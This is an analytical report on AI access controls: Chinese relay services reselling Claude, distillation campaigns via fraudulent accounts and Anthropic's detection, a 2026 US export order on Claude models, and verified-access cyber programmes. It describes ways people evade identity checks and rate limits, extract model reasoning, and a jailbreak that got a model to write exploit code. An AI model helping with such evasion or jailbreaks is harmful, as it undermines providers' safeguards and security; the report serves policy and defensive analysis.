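Honest relays could use such a test to prove their quality. It costs 24 cents for Opus 4.6, plus the cost of preparing the questions. But running it requires access to the official model, which most customers in China lack. Somebody abroad could publish questions for them, but a dishonest relay could then recognise those questions and send only them to the real Claude. A relay could also lower its risk of being caught by replacing only a small share of requests. The test catches 95% of relays that mix in a budget model only once they replace between 15% and 34% of requests, depending on the models.

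### Counting the relays

The best measurements of the market's size come from Team Cymru, and Markovic (2026) reported them in September 2026 in *80,000 relay servers help users in China*. The company confirmed 10,867 relays in eight days of scanning data and later raised the total to more than 80,000. Operators had spread the relays across 457 networks, and no hosting company carried more than about 11% of them.

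If the largest host removed every relay it hosts, nearly nine in ten relays would still be running. Anthropic could block traffic from all 457 networks, but it would lose every legitimate customer who uses them.

The researchers looked more closely at 304 relays on a few American hosts. More than 4,000 internet addresses in China and Hong Kong connected to these relays, and over eight days in late August they uploaded about 14 terabytes and downloaded more than 7. Only 17 of the relays sent traffic directly to Anthropic's API. The others may have served other models or reached Anthropic through further intermediaries, such as residential proxies. Team Cymru gave AI providers the addresses it had found, but a provider can't block a relay by its address if the relay's requests arrive from a different one.

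The 17 relays uploaded 58 times as much data to Anthropic as they downloaded. Markovic notes that this could be consistent with large-scale automated querying, such as distillation (training one model on another's outputs). It could also be consistent with ordinary programming, because a coding assistant typically resends the relevant files and the whole conversation with each request and may get back only a few changed lines. Team Cymru could see the volume and direction of the traffic, but not the prompts or answers.

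The traffic doesn't show how many people use relays either. One of the 4,000 addresses might belong to a single student or to an office of 500. The number of relay businesses may be lower than 80,000, because one operator can run many servers and some servers will be private relays that programmers set up for themselves. The increase from 10,867 to more than 80,000 may partly reflect a longer search. Team Cymru could also have missed some relays. More than 99% of the first 10,867 ran one of two related programs, and if Team Cymru identified relays mainly by recognising that software, it would have missed any that ran something else.

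### China's action against relays

Relays are generally illegal in China too. An AI service there has to register with the government and pass a security assessment, and most relays do neither. Qian wrote in spring 2026 that small operators usually went unpunished, but the business became more dangerous as it grew. She thought the government was not especially keen to stop Chinese developers from using advanced American models.

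Chinese authorities nevertheless took action against relay operators that summer. They can punish an operator, which Anthropic cannot do. When Anthropic closes a relay's accounts, the operator buys more. The trade still survived the summer, and Team Cymru recorded the heavy traffic described above in late August. There is no comparable count from the spring, so the market may have shrunk, grown or moved to less visible sellers.

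### Do the controls raise the cost?

Qian argues that each control has created a market for evading it. Geoblocking created demand for foreign servers, phone checks for rented numbers, card checks for payment middlemen, and selfie checks for people hired to pass them. She compares this with the way China's own internet censorship turned VPNs into a thriving business. *Inside the Gray Market for LLM Access* similarly argues that the restrictions fail to stop determined people and harm legitimate developers.

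She also thinks that relays make AI less safe. A provider that notices someone asking for help with a weapon wants to identify that person and cut them off. If the request comes through a relay, the provider sees an account that many unrelated people share, and that person's other requests may be spread across dozens of others. Closing the account inconveniences everyone who shares it but barely affects the dangerous user. People in China who might have used Claude under their own names if Anthropic had allowed it are instead hidden among the relay's other customers.

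The controls can be worthwhile even if they don't stop everybody. Anthropic's stated concern in 2025 was with companies that the Chinese government could compel, and such companies have more to lose than a student does. A bank or a chip designer would be reckless to send confidential code through an anonymous relay that might store it and might not even be using Claude. Ant used corporate accounts in Singapore and ByteDance paid for personal subscriptions, so both had apparently found better routes than a relay. Once Anthropic acts against those routes, such companies are left with worse ones.

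Suspensions can also make a relay unprofitable. Suppose an operator buys a $200 subscription that provides $3,000 of use a month at API prices. Reselling that use at 14% of the official rate brings in $420, or $14 a day, so the operator recovers the $200 after a little over 14 days. If Anthropic suspends the account on the tenth day, the operator has collected $140 and loses $60. The figures are invented, but they suggest that suspending accounts quickly matters more than adding another check at signup. If passing an ID check costs the operator $30, about the top price for a Worldcoin scan, the account has to last only about two days longer to pay for itself.

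Fast suspension works best against operators who pay for their accounts. It has little effect on those who use stolen cards or free credit, because they have spent almost nothing that they need to earn back. If Anthropic drives out the paying operators, the remaining relays may be more criminal. A relay that swaps models or sells its customers' data can keep its prices low even as its accounts become more expensive, so low prices aren't good evidence that the controls have failed.

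Stricter enforcement also costs Anthropic money. In the filing for its planned stock-market listing, the company disclosed that customers it had identified as breaking its rules provided 5% to 7% of its revenue in the first nine months of 2026. Revenue for the period was $33.2 billion, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says Customers It Flagged Accounted for 5% to 7% of Revenue* (2026), so these customers brought in $1.7 billion to $2.3 billion. The figure covers violations of every kind, and Anthropic did not give China's share, which Yuan assumes is large. The figure also excludes rule-breakers Anthropic never identified. Anthropic warned investors that tighter enforcement could slow its growth but did not estimate by how much.

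## False accounts used to copy models: detection by behaviour

Some AI companies use relay services to get Claude's answers in bulk and train their own models on them. Their accounts passed the registration checks with false identities, and Anthropic detected the accounts largely by monitoring their later activity.

### Why a rival wants the answers

AI companies routinely use distillation, or training one model on another's answers, to make smaller, cheaper versions of their own models. Distilling somebody else's model isn't illegal in itself, according to AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026), but OpenAI and Anthropic restrict customers from using their models' answers to build competing models.

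A former Alibaba engineer told Reuters that copying a model is attractive because a team can pay for one expensive query to solve a hard problem, then train on the solution as often as it likes. This is especially useful to a company that can't get enough chips. Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* points out that getting into a forbidden API is far easier than smuggling tens of thousands of processors and setting them up.

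The most valuable part of an answer is often the reasoning a model writes out before it replies. Anthropic tested how much this matters by training models on the reasoning of Claude Opus 4.8. According to Xu Chao's *Anthropic公布反蒸馏进展* ("Anthropic reports its progress against distillation"), a model trained on the full text scored 80.4% on a standard programming test, and one trained on summaries scored 71.8%. Providers therefore try to hide the full reasoning, and distillers write prompts to extract it.

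### The February disclosure

On February 23, 2026, Anthropic accused three Chinese companies of collecting more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. An exchange is one prompt and its answer. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) divides them as follows:

| Company | Exchanges | Main targets | Evidence that Anthropic cites |
|---|---|---|---|
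| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Reasoning, grading of answers, replies that avoid censored topics | Identical patterns, shared payment methods and coordinated timing; request metadata that led to specific researchers |
| Moonshot | Over 3.4 million | Tool use, coding, computer vision | Metadata that matched the public profiles of senior staff |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | Coding, tool use | Metadata, infrastructure, and timing that matched the company's published product plans |

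The companies used relay services, which spread the requests across Anthropic's API and several cloud platforms. One relay network ran more than 20,000 accounts at once and mixed the distillation requests with requests from unrelated customers. Anthropic has since tightened verification for educational accounts, security researchers and start-ups, the programmes most often exploited to set up false accounts.

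Anthropic had to link the accounts to each other before it could work out who was behind them. A single prompt was rarely enough to reveal copying. Anthropic's example is a prompt asking Claude to act as an expert data analyst and explain its reasoning fully. Thousands of honest customers might send that, but it becomes suspicious when hundreds of accounts together send variations of it tens of thousands of times, all aimed at the same narrow skill.

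Similarity between two accounts isn't enough either. A provider with a million accounts has about 500 billion pairs. If one unrelated pair in a million happened to use similar prompts at similar times, the provider would have 500,000 false links. Several hundred unrelated accounts are much less likely to all resemble one another and share payment methods. An ordinary company could still produce such a group by giving 300 employees the same prompt and the same corporate card, so the provider also has to look at what the group is asking for.

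Anthropic attributed the groups to particular companies by comparing internet addresses, infrastructure details, and request metadata. In some cases, other companies had seen the same actors on their own platforms. Anthropic says it has high confidence in all three attributions. It described the kinds of evidence but did not publish the records, so outsiders can't check the attributions.

The companies had collected a great deal by the time they were detected, and banning an account doesn't recover the answers already copied. Anthropic noticed MiniMax's campaign while it was still running, before MiniMax had released the model it was training. When Anthropic launched a new model during the campaign, MiniMax moved nearly half of its traffic to the new model within 24 hours. Anthropic didn't say when the campaigns began or how many exchanges had gone through before it noticed them.

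### About 670 exchanges per account

Sixteen million exchanges across 24,000 accounts is an average of about 670 per account. If the companies had spread them evenly over 30 days, each account would have made about 22 a day. A programmer using a coding assistant can easily exceed that, because the assistant sends many requests on its own while it works through a task.

Some accounts were much busier than the average. Moonshot used "hundreds" of accounts for its 3.4 million exchanges, an average of more than 3,400 each. The other two companies averaged roughly 570 per account.

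Anthropic later published enough figures to do the same calculation for several more campaigns. eWeek's *Anthropic Accuses Alibaba of Extracting 28M Claude Responses* reports that, in a June letter to two US senators, Anthropic accused people linked to Alibaba of using almost 25,000 accounts between April 22 and June 5. The other figures come from Anthropic's *Threat intelligence report September 2026* (2026).

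| Campaign | Length | Exchanges | Accounts | Per account per day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba, April to June | 45 days | 28 million | 25,000 | 25 |
| Alibaba, busiest day | 1 day | Nearly 3 million | 3,500 | 860 |
| Xiaomi, March and April | 20 days | 400,000 | 1,500 | 13 |
| Moonshot, requests from its own customers | 10 days | 300,000 | 5,380 | 6 |

The daily figures are approximate and exclude any traffic that other relay customers sent through the same accounts. Even so, only Alibaba's busiest day looks unusual for a single account.

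A limit on each account would therefore do little unless it was very strict. If Anthropic had allowed each account 20 exchanges a day, the 24,000 accounts could still have made 480,000 a day and reached 16 million in just over a month. To make the collection take a year, Anthropic would have had to allow each account fewer than two exchanges a day, which would have made Claude useless to its paying customers.

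A looser limit would at least make the busiest campaigns more expensive. With a limit of 100 exchanges per account per day, Alibaba would have needed 30,000 accounts on its busiest day instead of 3,500. But it had reportedly used 25,000 accounts that spring, and many honest programmers would reach the limit by midday.

Counting requests across a group of linked accounts works better. If 3,000 accounts each send 25 requests a day, no single account stands out, but together they send 75,000. In September, Anthropic said it tries to attribute suspicious accounts to an organisation so that it can act against all of them instead of banning them one at a time.

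Detection by behaviour still depends on the customer wanting a lot of data. In a 2024 paper, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University described selecting about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 model and turning them into 10,750 training examples in two languages. They used these examples to further train a version of Alibaba's Qwen. One account could collect 5,000 answers in a month at 170 a day. A provider that looked only for mass collection would probably miss it.

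### Whose traffic is it?

By September, Anthropic had attributed campaigns to seven Chinese companies: Alibaba, Moonshot, DeepSeek, Zhipu (known abroad as Z.ai), Xiaomi, SenseTime and MiniMax. It counted more than 151 million exchanges by Alibaba between May and July, over nine times the total it had announced for three companies in February. It also counted 12.1 million exchanges by DeepSeek in 14 days of July, up from an earlier count of 150,000.

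Alibaba had two main pools of false accounts. When Anthropic banned the first pool, which had nearly 5,000 accounts, Alibaba quickly moved its traffic to the second. Some accounts in the second pool were also passing on requests from Alibaba's competitors DeepSeek and Xiaomi, so it would have been wrong to attribute every request in that pool to Alibaba.

Some of the requests also came from ordinary people who didn't know they were using Claude. Anthropic found that Moonshot and DeepSeek had forwarded some of their customers' prompts to Claude, shown the customers the answers, and saved at least some of the exchanges for training. One customer, whom Anthropic thought was probably affiliated with the Chinese military, had uploaded surveillance footage of a single person, believing that Moonshot's model would analyse it. Prompts like these don't look like a distiller's, because real customers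 wrote them for their own purposes.

Whether the person behind a relay is a student or a researcher at Alibaba hardly matters when Anthropic decides to close an account, because it forbids both from using the relay. The distinction matters a great deal if Anthropic wants to name a company publicly, or if the US government wants to punish one. A mistaken government listing could cut a company off from American suppliers, which is much worse than wrongly losing an account.

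A company does not always need its own accounts to copy a model. Anthropic says that SenseTime bought records of other people's conversations with Claude from data vendors. A company that buys saved conversations sends no requests to Claude, so Anthropic cannot detect it by its behaviour. Anthropic also says that MiniMax set up a relay service through a shell company with no visible link to MiniMax. The service offered only American models, and Anthropic concluded that MiniMax had created it to collect customers' exchanges with them.

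### Blocking requests as well as accounts

Anthropic began to protect the reasoning itself, so that distillers would get less from accounts it had not yet caught. Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026), published on October 12, reports early evidence that the company had cut the data distillers harvest by about 90% to 99%. A Reuters report in Deccan Chronicle, *Anthropic Says New Safeguards Sharply Reduce AI Distillation Attacks* (2026), specifies that the figure refers to reasoning tokens. It presumably can't include tokens taken by people Anthropic hasn't noticed.

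Claude now gives customers a summary of its reasoning instead of the full text. On the newest models, API accounts created after August 31 can't edit the earlier part of a conversation, which distillers had done to make Claude reveal more. Software called a classifier also blocks requests that seem designed to extract reasoning. Anthropic has banned tens of thousands of accounts linked to distillation, some less than two hours after they began. At the rate of Alibaba's busiest day, an account would get about 70 exchanges in two hours, compared with the average of 670 in February.

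Xu also describes the burden on legitimate customers. Some developers had to rewrite their software because of the ban on editing conversations. The classifier wrongly flags fewer than 0.1% of requests, but with a hypothetical 100 million innocent requests a day, that could mean nearly 100,000 errors. Since September 24, Anthropic has charged for requests that the classifier blocks, including those it blocks by mistake. Anthropic also gave up what it called meaningful revenue by turning away trillions of tokens' worth of paid requests.

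Distillers can also go to another provider. When Zhipu tried to copy the hacking skills of Anthropic's Fable model, Fable's safeguards hindered the attempt, and Zhipu's employees switched to an older Claude model and another American company's leading model. Anthropic says they chose these models because they thought the safeguards were weaker.

Providers could share what they know about false accounts, but antitrust law means competitors have to be careful about exchanging information. Just Security's *From Diagnosis to Deterrence* cites an April Bloomberg report that uncertainty over the rules was limiting such exchanges. It recommends official guidance like the statement US agencies issued in 2014 on sharing cybersecurity information.

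### Official warnings, but few penalties

Other American companies had made similar complaints. In February 2026, OpenAI accused DeepSeek of distilling its models, according to The Next Web's *White House accuses China of industrial-scale AI model distillation*. Google reported that month that it had disrupted attempts that used more than 100,000 prompts to extract Gemini's reasoning. The Hacker News quotes Google as saying that such attempts mainly threaten model developers and typically not ordinary users.

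The White House took up the complaint on April 23. In a memorandum, Donald Trump's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, wrote that foreign groups, mainly Chinese ones, were deliberately distilling American models on an industrial scale (Michigan Public, 2026). Kratsios promised to share intelligence with American companies, help them develop defences and "explore" ways to hold the foreign companies accountable. In *AI Distillation Attacks*, the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS) called for specific accountability mechanisms to supplement the memorandum.

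In a joint advisory on September 8, the US National Security Agency (NSA), the FBI and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) said that DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai had taken billions of tokens in millions of interactions since at least late 2024. MeriTalk lists variants of Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok among the targets. These totals are imprecise, since Anthropic alone counted 151 million exchanges by Alibaba in three months. Defense One's *China is trying to steal US AI models' secrets, intel agencies warn* (2026) reports that the agencies also thought the Chinese government was probably aware of the campaigns.

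The warnings had not led to sanctions or listings by mid-October. Zhou (2026), in *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models*, found that the government had not put any of the companies on the Entity List over distillation. Collins (2026), in *The US almost blacklisted DeepSeek for contributing to China’s military and intelligence*, reports that the government nearly listed DeepSeek for a different reason, its alleged help to China's military and intelligence services, but the White House held back to avoid raising tensions before a meeting between Donald Trump and Xi Jinping. Anthropic had not announced any lawsuit when it accused the first three companies in February, according to Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic claims 3 Chinese companies ripped it off*.

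The Deterring American AI Model Theft Act, a bill that the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved in April, would require the government to publish a list of companies that extract American models. Officials would then decide whether to add those companies and certain majority-owned affiliates to the Entity List, and the president could block their property. The bill also covers operators of false-account networks. Just Security supports it but warns that listings would require a lot of new screening by American cloud providers and model platforms. They would have to recognise the listed companies' affiliates, which is the problem Microsoft had in Russia.

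### Does distillation matter that much?

China's embassy in Washington called the White House accusation "pure slander", according to PC Gamer. Chinese officials defended distillation as a standard technique in talks with the US Commerce Department in Chengdu in July. They said they were open to acting against intellectual-property theft but made no concrete commitments. Alibaba did not respond when Reuters asked in November about its researchers' published use of OpenAI models.

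In the United States, many people online found it hard to sympathise with Anthropic, which had paid $1.5 billion in 2025 to settle a lawsuit by authors whose books it had allegedly downloaded from pirate libraries. Interconnects took the complaint more seriously but argued that Anthropic had exaggerated its importance. It said DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges would have a negligible effect on a major model. The exchanges by Moonshot and MiniMax, however, might amount to 150 to 400 billion tokens, assuming 10,000 to 25,000 tokens each, enough to make a real difference. For comparison, the open American model Olmo 3 used 20 billion tokens for a similar stage of training.

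However, having a model's answers isn't enough to copy it. Training on them sometimes makes another model worse, for reasons researchers don't fully understand. The best models also depend heavily on reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from its own attempts at a task. Most of the computing goes into generating those attempts, and another model can't do this for it.

The argument about DeepSeek has weakened, since Anthropic later attributed 80 times as many exchanges to it in two weeks. The wider argument is harder to settle. CyberScoop reports that the joint advisory calls distillation "the core—not merely a supplement" of the companies' strategy, and a US official told Reuters that it was the main reason Chinese models had narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with the Chinese developers disagreed, saying that engineering, algorithms, data and model design had also contributed.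 Anthropic has an interest in the answer, because it supports export controls on chips and argues that distillation makes those controls look less effective than they are.

The best test is what happens to the Chinese companies when distillation becomes harder. Z.ai missed its planned November 2026 release of its next flagship model. A single anonymous source familiar with the matter blamed the delay partly on increasingly effective safeguards against distillation, according to The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026). Z.ai did not immediately comment. On November 23 it released a smaller model instead, and said that a new design let the model match others three or four times its size.

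## The June 2026 order on foreign nationals, and lists of approved users

The US government mostly responded to distillation by Chinese companies with warnings, but it used export controls against an American company, Anthropic. On June 12, 2026, the Commerce Department required Anthropic to get a licence before letting any foreign national, anywhere in the world, use its two newest models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic had no reliable way to tell which users were foreign nationals, so it shut off both models for everyone. Two weeks later the government exempted organisations on an approved list, and four days after that it withdrew the order.

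### From June 9 to July 1

Anthropic had released Mythos 5 and Fable 5 on Tuesday, June 9. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), they share an underlying model but have different safeguards. Mythos 5 can find and exploit software flaws better than all but the most skilled human experts, and Anthropic offered it only to a small group of organisations doing defensive security work. Fable 5 was for the public, and its classifiers blocked many requests related to hacking.

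Researchers at Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, found a jailbreak, a way past a model's safeguards, and used it to get Fable to identify several software flaws and write code showing how to exploit one of them. The government and Anthropic disagree about how serious this was. David Sacks, the former White House AI czar, said that the administration asked Anthropic to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and that Anthropic refused (Rozenshtein, 2026, *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*). Anthropic called the jailbreak narrow and the flaws minor. A person close to the company told Reuters that the government had tested Fable 5 before its release and approved it (Dawn, 2026, *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence*).

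The letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick reached Anthropic at 5:21 p.m. Eastern Time on Friday, June 12. In it, Lutnick threatened "prompt criminal and civil penalties" for any failure to comply. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the order covered even the company's own foreign employees. Anthropic disabled both models by midnight and left its other models running.

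On Sunday, June 14, more than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts asked the government to lift the restrictions. Anthropic's technical staff met officials at the Commerce Department the next day. On June 18, four members of Congress, two from each party, sent Lutnick 12 questions, including whether other public models had the same abilities and whether the department had tested those models against the same standard (Office of Rep. Liccardo, 2026). An Anthropic customer sued on June 23. The shutdown had also cut off the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body, while it was testing the models.

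Lutnick sent a second letter on June 26. It exempted organisations named in an annex, their foreign employees and Anthropic's foreign employees from the licence requirement for Mythos 5. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reports that Lutnick kept the right to change the list "at any time". Fable 5 remained unavailable. On June 30 Lutnick withdrew the controls on both models, and Fable 5 returned to users worldwide on July 1, nineteen days after the shutdown.

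By then Anthropic had trained a new classifier that blocks Amazon's technique more than 99% of the time and passes the blocked requests to an older model. The classifier also blocks more harmless requests during ordinary coding and debugging. None of the measures Anthropic announced would help it check a user's nationality. Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* notes that it was unclear which changes had persuaded officials. But the government seems to have ended its order restricting who could use the models because it became more comfortable with what they would do.

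Anthropic's later tests cast doubt on whether the order was necessary. Several less capable models, including the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could identify the same flaws Fable found. Every model Anthropic tested, even its small Haiku 4.5, could write the same exploit code. If those results are right, the foreigners who were cut off could have got everything in Amazon's report elsewhere. Anthropic had an interest in that conclusion, though. Officials may also have worried less about those flaws than about what a better version of the jailbreak would let people do.

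### The legal grounds

The June 12 order was an "is informed" letter, which tells a single company that it needs a licence for certain exports. Such letters take effect immediately, without public consultation. According to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”*, the Commerce Department has sent them fairly regularly to stop exports of semiconductors and chipmaking equipment to particular Chinese customers.

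Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) identifies two legal grounds in the letter. The first is a section of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 that allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. An export control expert told Reuters that the department had never used this power before. The second is a rule that lets BIS require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military intelligence services in countries of concern, such as China and Russia.

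The military-intelligence rule applies to specific countries, but the order covered foreigners from every country, so a Canadian programmer needed a licence just as a Russian intelligence officer did. Mayer Brown found no precedent for using these grounds to control access by every foreign person, whatever their country or purpose. The government might have argued that people could easily evade a ban on a few countries by using relay services in others. That would be a practical reason for a worldwide order, but it wouldn't show that the rule permits one.

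The order was also the first to treat an AI model itself as a controlled item. A Biden-era rule would have controlled model weights, but the Trump administration dropped it in May 2025. The order treated the use of a model over the internet as an export. BIS had long said in published opinions that the use of cloud services was not an export, and Congress was still considering a bill to change that.

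The government's best argument for calling this an export relies on the "deemed export" rule. If a company releases controlled technology to a foreign person inside the United States, the law treats the release as an export to that person's home country. For example, an American chip company that shows a controlled design to an Indian engineer in Texas has, for legal purposes, exported it to India.

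Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* argues that using Fable doesn't fit this rule, because the user receives only answers. Commerce could reply that a rival can extract the technology from those answers through distillation. The essay compares this with object code, the form of a program that a computer runs. The rules exclude object code from deemed exports, even though a skilled engineer can laboriously reconstruct the source code from it. By the same reasoning, the possibility of distillation shouldn't make an answer a release of the model. The comparison works well as a reading of the rules, but distillation was already a practical concern by June.

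Rozenshtein, a law professor, thought the government's authority was plausible but depended on what the government was controlling. Model weights fit the export rules best, but a control on weights would affect only some of Anthropic's staff. An answer from the model might count as controlled technology if it contained information needed to build a controlled cyberweapon. That would justify blocking such answers. But to justify blocking all foreign use, the government would have to show that Anthropic's filters couldn't stop those answers, and this was disputed.

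Centre Law Group's *Two Export-Control Readings of the Fable 5 Suspension* makes the case for the government. It argues that export controls have always covered intangible technology, and that if officials thought a jailbreak could give foreigners dangerous abilities, the cautious course was to stop access first and debate the technical merits afterwards. This is a good defence of the order's speed but a less convincing one of its breadth, since the department could have sent a letter covering fewer countries just as quickly.

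The customer's lawsuit might have settled some of this. Legion LegalTech, a company in San Jose, California, had built its software platform for lawyers on Anthropic's models, and its development team included Canadians working from Canada. The Next Web's *Legion LegalTech sues US over Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shutdown* (2026) reports that the company called the harm "immediate, irreparable, and existential" and asked a federal court in Washington to cancel the order. MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US* (2026) reports that the company argued the government had exceeded the 2018 act.

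Legion dropped the case after Anthropic restored access, so the court never decided whether using a model is an export. Diana Shutzer, one of Legion's lawyers, complained that an agency had been able to shut off commercial AI "without warning, without evidence, and without process", as quoted in Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360*. The government withdrew the controls on these two models but did not give up the legal theory, and it could send another company a similar letter.

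### Why nationality is harder to check than location

An internet address gives a provider some evidence of where a user is, but nothing in a request indicates the user's citizenship. A Brazilian student and an American student in the same Boston dormitory may share an internet address, use the same kind of laptop and pay with cards from the same bank.

Under the export rules, a "foreign person" is broadly someone who is neither a US citizen nor a lawful permanent resident. A passport helps to establish this but isn't always enough. An Indian engineer with a US green card may use a controlled model, even with only an Indian passport. A dual French and US citizen may use it too, but would fail the check by showing the French passport. Many Americans have no passport, and American driving licences usually don't indicate citizenship. Anthropic would have needed to ask some people for a second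 document and verify that too.

Anthropic was already asking selected users for photo ID and a selfie, but extending this to all of Fable's users on a Friday evening was a much larger task. The company describes Fable as a model it had deployed to hundreds of millions of people. Suppose that 200 million people use a model and 50 million of them are US citizens or permanent residents. If a document check wrongly passes 1% of the other 150 million, 1.5 million foreign persons keep their access. If it wrongly refuses 2% of the permitted users, it shuts out a million of them. A ban on foreigners, unlike a sanctions list, excludes most of the world, so even a good check lets many excluded people through.

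Company accounts are another problem because the provider contracts with the company and may know little about its staff. Legion was an American customer with an American address and would presumably have passed an ownership check. A location check might have detected its developers in Canada but would have missed a Canadian employee in the San Jose office.

The employer is better placed to sort its staff. Defence contractors and chipmakers have done so for decades under technology control plans, which are written procedures for deciding who may see controlled technology. According to Just Security's *Vetting Foreign AI Talent*, a plan covers matters such as physical security, computer access, staff screening and training. The article recommends stricter checks for employees with more dangerous access. Most AI company staff would need only a status check and a comparison with official lists.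 Employees who could copy a model's weights or switch off its safeguards would face a detailed questionnaire and continuous vetting.

These plans take a lot of work. For each foreign employee who needs a licence, the employer has to file an application, enclose a résumé and keep the person away from the controlled work until the government decides. In California, where most leading AI companies have their headquarters, an employer that hires an outside investigator to check an employee's background must also disclose what the check covers and let the employee request the report. A company may accept all this for a hundred engineers who design missiles, but it is much less likely to do so for every employee who might use a chatbot for routine tasks such as tidying up a spreadsheet.

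The AI companies themselves would have particular difficulty because they depend on foreign researchers. *Vetting Foreign AI Talent* cites an estimate that about 70% of leading AI researchers based in the United States in 2023 were foreign-born or had studied abroad. Many of them are probably citizens or permanent residents, so the order would have affected a smaller share, but Rozenshtein pointed out that it might exclude some of the people Anthropic needed to fix the jailbreak. The second letter solved this problem for Mythos 5 by exempting Anthropic's foreign staff.

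Sometimes no identifiable person is using the model. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* warned companies to look for internal tools, sales platforms and autonomous agents that sent requests to the models. A shop's customer-service chatbot might use a single API key to answer thousands of visitors from dozens of countries. The provider sees one American customer, and the shop has no reason to check its visitors' nationality. An agent might also run overnight on an American manager's instructions and leave a report for colleagues in four countries. Some company software automatically switches to the newest model, so a business might have been using Fable without anyone there choosing it.

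A model that runs on its provider's servers has a chokepoint, as Anthropic showed by turning off Fable worldwide in a few hours. This weakens the argument of the R Street Institute, a think tank that called the order "a bad idea applied badly", that export controls work only where there are physical chokepoints, such as shipments of goods with serial numbers. However, Anthropic lacked the information to turn Fable off for only some users.

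### Mythos and a list of approved organisations

The June 26 letter avoided the nationality problem by approving organisations and exempting all their foreign employees. Anthropic then only had to check whether a customer was on the list. If a listed bank employed a Canadian or Chinese engineer, neither Anthropic nor the bank needed a separate licence for that person. In effect, the government trusted each organisation to control its own staff.

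Anthropic had used a similar design since April, when it gave Mythos Preview, an earlier version of the model, to a group of invited organisations under the name Project Glasswing. According to Fortune (2026), Anthropic reported that the model had found thousands of zero-day vulnerabilities, which are flaws unknown to the software's makers. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* explains that the company chose organisations that secure the world's most critical software. Anthropic wanted to give them time to repair flaws before attackers got models with similar abilities.

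About 200 firms had joined Glasswing before the June shutdown, and the second letter cleared roughly 100 companies and federal agencies, according to Shopifreaks (2026), an e-commerce news site. If these figures are right, at least half of the earlier participants had to keep waiting. Foreign partners were among them. When the government lifted the controls on June 30, Anthropic had restored Mythos 5 only to some US organisations. Although it no longer needed a licence, it was still coordinating with the government on access for the other American and international participants.

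Anthropic widened access again in August by adding Mythos 5 to Claude Security, one of its security products. Anthropic and the government also continued to admit organisations to Glasswing. SecurityWeek reports that this expansion focused on organisations that protect critical infrastructure and meet strict security requirements. These requirements make sense because a hacker who breaks into an approved company might be able to use Mythos through its account. But they also make it harder for a small water company to join, even though it may need the help more than a large bank does.

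### The limit on GPT-5.6

On June 26, the day of Lutnick's second letter, OpenAI accepted a limit on access to its own new models. *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (OpenAI, 2026) says the government had asked the company to begin with a small group of trusted partners, whose participation OpenAI had shared with the government. The Stack cites a Bloomberg report that 20 partners got access. OpenAI objected to making this the normal procedure, saying this kept the best tools from developers, businesses and people defending computer systems.

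The administration cleared GPT-5.6 for a broad launch on July 8, according to an Axios report cited in the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*. The restriction had lasted 12 days and, by OpenAI's account, was based on a request rather than an order. The Center for American Progress, a think tank critical of the administration, argues that the recent export controls on Anthropic served as an implicit threat to every other developer. It contrasts this with the June 2 executive order, which said it created no mandatory licensing requirement for new models.

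The center also worries about who gets onto a list of trusted partners. It imagines the government giving the Republican National Committee early access to a powerful model before an election, but not the Democratic National Committee. The government could also hold back one company's model and release a competitor's. Both of the center's examples are hypothetical, but the government finalised its framework for new models in August and declined to publish it, so a company left off a list would have trouble finding out why or challenging the decision.

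### Verified access for security work

A security team may ask a model to write code that exploits a flaw to find out whether the flaw is dangerous, and a criminal may send an identical request. A classifier that reads only the request has to block both or allow both. OpenAI and Anthropic therefore set up programmes that give more freedom to users who show who they are and what they do.

OpenAI started Trusted Access for Cyber in February 2026. In April, OpenAI's *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026) promised "clear, objective criteria", including strong identity checks, so that the company wouldn't decide arbitrarily who could defend themselves. The programme became part of Daybreak, OpenAI's wider cybersecurity programme. Both individuals and organisations can apply. Under the June rules, a company might have to describe its security work, its intended tasks and the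 account it would use. Neither applying nor buying a contract guaranteed approval.

The June rules also covered software that acts for many people. Members could not resell their access or use it in products for outside customers. They had to reserve a separate workspace for internal security work and could test only systems that they owned or had explicit permission to test. Legion, for example, could have used such a workspace to look for flaws in its own program, but not to answer questions from the lawyers who subscribe to it. These limits make it easier for OpenAI to tell whose work an account is doing, but they exclude security companies that want to build the model into a product.

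In August OpenAI divided Daybreak into two tiers, Blue and Red (OpenAI, *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows*, 2026). Blue gives access to general models without some of the usual filters, for work such as reviewing code and analysing malicious software. Red gives access to special models for more aggressive work, such as writing exploits. OpenAI tested the models on advanced requests that included getting around a login and chaining several exploits together. GPT-5.6 Sol completed 1.5% of them with ordinary access and 2.0% with Blue access, while GPT-5.6-Cyber, the Red model, completed 95.0%. On this kind of work, Blue access makes almost no difference, and most of the risk from admitting the wrong person lies in Red.

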